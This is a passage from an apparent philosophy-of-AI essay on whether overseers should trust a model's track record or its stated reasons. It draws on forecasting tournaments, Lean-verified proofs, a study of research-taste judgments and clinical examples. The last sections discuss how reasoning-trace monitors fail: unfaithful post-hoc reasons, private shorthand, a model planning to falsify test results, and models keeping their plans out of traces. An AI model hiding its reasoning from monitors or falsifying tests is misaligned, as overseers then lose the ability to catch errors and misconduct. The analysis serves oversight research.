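Schmidt and Blatt also distinguish between a belief being justified and someone being able to show that it is. On Goldman's theory, the officer can be justified in believing the robot even if nobody has any idea that it is reliable. That kind of justification doesn't help the commander who has to decide whether to send the robot in. She needs reasons she can access and defend, and Durán and Formanek themselves ask for such reasons. Schmidt and Blatt add that the reasons should be more thorough when the stakes are higher.

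Most users can't gather these reasons alone. Schmidt and Blatt therefore propose certifiers, institutions that test systems and their users against public standards. A certifier would need what they call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts, important design choices, and problems its developers foresee. For example, KIARA's radiation map works for solid objects, but radiation in a contaminated laboratory may come from other sources. An officer who hasn't been told this could trust the map where it fails.

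This makes the choice between record and reasons less stark, because a record that an overseer or her certifier has seen is one of her reasons. The remaining question is which evidence is worth collecting, and the answer depends on the task.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is the easiest case for someone who wants a record. The platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI "bots" answer questions about future events, and compares them with professional forecasters. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, all of which had answers by the end of May. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means that the bots and professionals did equally well.

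| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which draws on a separate record kept by the institute, comes to a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people who have forecast exceptionally well in the past. Someone deciding whether to use the best bots' forecasts can rely on results like these without reading the bots' reasoning.

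She does have to check whose record it is. The summer score belongs to a team of the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Records also go out of date. Anyone who judged the bots in early 2026 by their mid-2025 results would have greatly underestimated them, and a new model could also be worse than the one it replaced. Success on questions that settle within months is weak evidence about a forecast for 2050, since nobody has yet been able to score such forecasts.

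### Machine-checked mathematics

A mathematical proof can be convincing even if its author has no track record. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers in which an internal AI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A space has the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere if a continuous, reversible map matches the two. According to the conjecture, a smooth map with a smooth inverse must then also exist. The model found "exotic" spheres, which have the same topology as the ordinary sphere but no such smooth map to it.

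The release includes a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions and axioms. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public build accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's standard axioms and leaves no step unproved. Anyone can run such a check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* says of another OpenAI result. The theorem would be just as certain if the model had failed in its previous 99 attempts.

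The kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes in a report on ten earlier results that a mathematician still has to confirm that each statement matches the open problem. A mismatch could arise even on the ordinary number line, where the function y = x³ is smooth and reversible but its inverse isn't smooth at zero. It would be easy to prove in Lean that this map is not a smooth equivalence, but that wouldn't show that the line is exotic, because the map y = x is a smooth equivalence. A proof that a sphere is exotic has to rule out every possible map. If the formal statement ruled out only one, Lean would still accept a correct proof of it, even though the sphere might not be exotic.

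An overseer also has to know which results the check covers. The Lean proof uses a technique based on counting mathematical objects called monopoles to show that one counterexample exists. The lead paper uses a different argument, based on a theory called Khovanov homology. Morrison, who helped develop the methods behind that argument, joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense", and started a public project to write one. The Lean theorem also doesn't cover the claim that there are infinitely many exotic spheres. Readers can therefore treat the conjecture as settled but have to follow the papers to assess the rest.

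Most people who accept the theorem because Lean accepted it won't have followed the proof, which may be as opaque to them as any other large computation. They rely on Lean's kernel because it is a reliable checker. Hila would say that only those who understand the proof have reflective knowledge of the theorem. So with machine checking, people still rely on a reliable process, but that process is a much simpler program than the model.

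A valid proof supports its conclusion even if the model reached that conclusion by a different route. In May 2026 mathematicians verified an AI model's disproof of a conjecture associated with Paul Erdős. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that outside experts had seen only an edited version of the model's train of thought. They didn't need the original to check the proof.

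### Judging research proposals

An overseer who asks a model which of two AI safety projects to fund has much less evidence for judging the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) points out that such research often concerns the risks of future systems, so nobody can check a judgment against the facts. It instead compares models' judgments with the preferences of experienced researchers.

Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgments made with strong confidence. For the final test, they kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least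 two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experts agree with 77% of these preferences.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the researchers' preferences, give or take about ten points, and most of the others were close to chance. At its low effort setting, which gives it less time to reason, Fable 5 agreed with only 48%. This is a poor record. Even a score of 77% would show only that a model shares these researchers' preferences on pairs where one of them had a clear favourite, not that the preferred projects make AI safer.

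The models' written reasons were mainly useful for finding what was wrong with their judgments. Baig and colleagues told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. But when both proposals came from the same question, the models' justifications suggested that this drove 42% of the predictions. So the researchers removed the question, and accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points. There were only 18 such pairs, but the researchers were right to treat the stated reasons as a hypothesis about what the models were responding to, and to test it.

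A track record may be possible for part of this task. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents read a new paper, propose five cheap experiments and, before running any of them, predict whether each result will meet a preregistered threshold. The agents were worse at judging their proposals than at making them. This method turns some questions of research judgment into forecasting questions, but an experiment can meet its threshold and still not lead to anything useful, so a good record would cover only part of what a funder needs to know.

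### When to use which

An overseer does better to check a system's record than its reasons when similar cases keep coming up and someone later learns the truth about enough of them. The new case must also belong to the same class as the old ones, which raises the reference class problem again. For example, Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark came close to local doctors' best diagnoses.

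Relying on a system can also undermine its record. Durán describes a model that predicted patients' risk from pneumonia and rated those with asthma as low risk. The prediction was statistically accurate because hospitals gave these patients different care. If doctors had relied on it to send them home, the patients would have lost the care that made it accurate. A doctor could not have learned this from the model's past accuracy, but would have seen the problem by asking why asthma should lower the risk.

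Checking the reasons is better than checking the record when a case is new, or when the stakes call for a longer record than anyone can collect. The overseer must be able to follow the reasons. A valid proof is enough even if the model didn't use it. But most reasons are incomplete, so it matters whether the model used them. Suppose a doctor confirms the clinic's figures and the arithmetic behind a 63% chance of a fracture. Those figures support 63% however the model arrived at it. But the model may have settled on its answer for some other reason and then mentioned only the evidence that fits, as models sometimes do with planted hints. If so, the doctor can't assume that it would have mentioned a sign pointing the other way. She also can't use the stated reasons to predict how it will judge the next patient.

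An overseer can combine the two approaches by keeping a record of her own checks. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right. A doctor reads the model's reasons for each answer and accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

| Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Passed her check | 720 | 60 | 92% |
| Failed her check | 80 | 140 | 36% |

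She now has good grounds for trusting a new answer that passes, even when she can't follow every detail. For funding decisions like those in TASTE, she can't build such a table, because she never learns which answers were right. She should then give little weight to a model's "90%" and treat its reasons as suggestions for what to look into.

### Persuasive reasons

Reading reasons can also make an overseer worse off. The improvement in the table depends on wrong answers failing the check more often than right ones. If the model argues equally well for whatever it has concluded, 90% of its wrong answers might pass too. Then 720 of the 900 answers that passed would be right, the same 80% as before. The doctor would have learned nothing from the arguments but would probably feel more confident. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because developers who train a model on people's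 approval may simply be rewarding arguments that people find convincing.

The best reply is that the overseer doesn't have to judge an argument as a whole. She can compare a figure with the clinic's records, redo a multiplication, or open a study that the model cites. She can also ask a colleague to check one step without telling him the conclusion. Good writing doesn't make an argument more likely to pass any of these checks. The proof assistant Lean is the extreme case, because its kernel checks only the formal proof.

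Several checks can be much stronger than one. If answers must pass two independent checks, each with the pass rates in the table, 648 right answers and 18 wrong ones will pass, so 97% of the accepted answers are right. However, the checks will also reject 152 right answers. This calculation holds only if the checks are independent. A second language model trained on much the same text may miss the same errors and so add very little.

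Checking each step of an argument doesn't reveal what the argument leaves out, and it works badly for judgments that weigh many considerations at once. A case for funding a project could contain only true factual statements even if the project would waste money. For such judgments, an overseer should at least measure how easily she is persuaded, by having some arguments for false conclusions mixed in, learning which they were only after she has judged them, and counting how many she accepted.

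### Monitoring reasoning traces

Some developers have people or other models read a model's reasoning traces to catch errors or misconduct before they do harm. This checks the model's reasons, so it works only if the monitor can follow the trace and the trace contains the considerations that guide the model. It fails if the trace is in a private shorthand the monitor can't read, or if it is a plausible story written after the decision.

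A suspicious trace is usually more informative than a clean one. If a trace contains a plan to falsify test results, the overseer has good reason to step in, even if the model's traces are often incomplete. A clean trace is reassuring only if the model would have needed to write down such a plan to carry it out. This is more likely for difficult tasks, like the algebra problems for which Lanham and colleagues' model relied on its trace.

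A language model used as a monitor is also opaque, so Durán and Jongsma's objection to opaque explanations seems to apply to it. A record can help, and developers can build one by planting misconduct in some traces, leaving others harmless, and counting how often the monitor tells them apart. But planted misconduct may be easier to recognise than real misconduct. A monitor that catches 95 of 100 planted cases has no comparable record on a model that has learned to keep its plans out of the trace.
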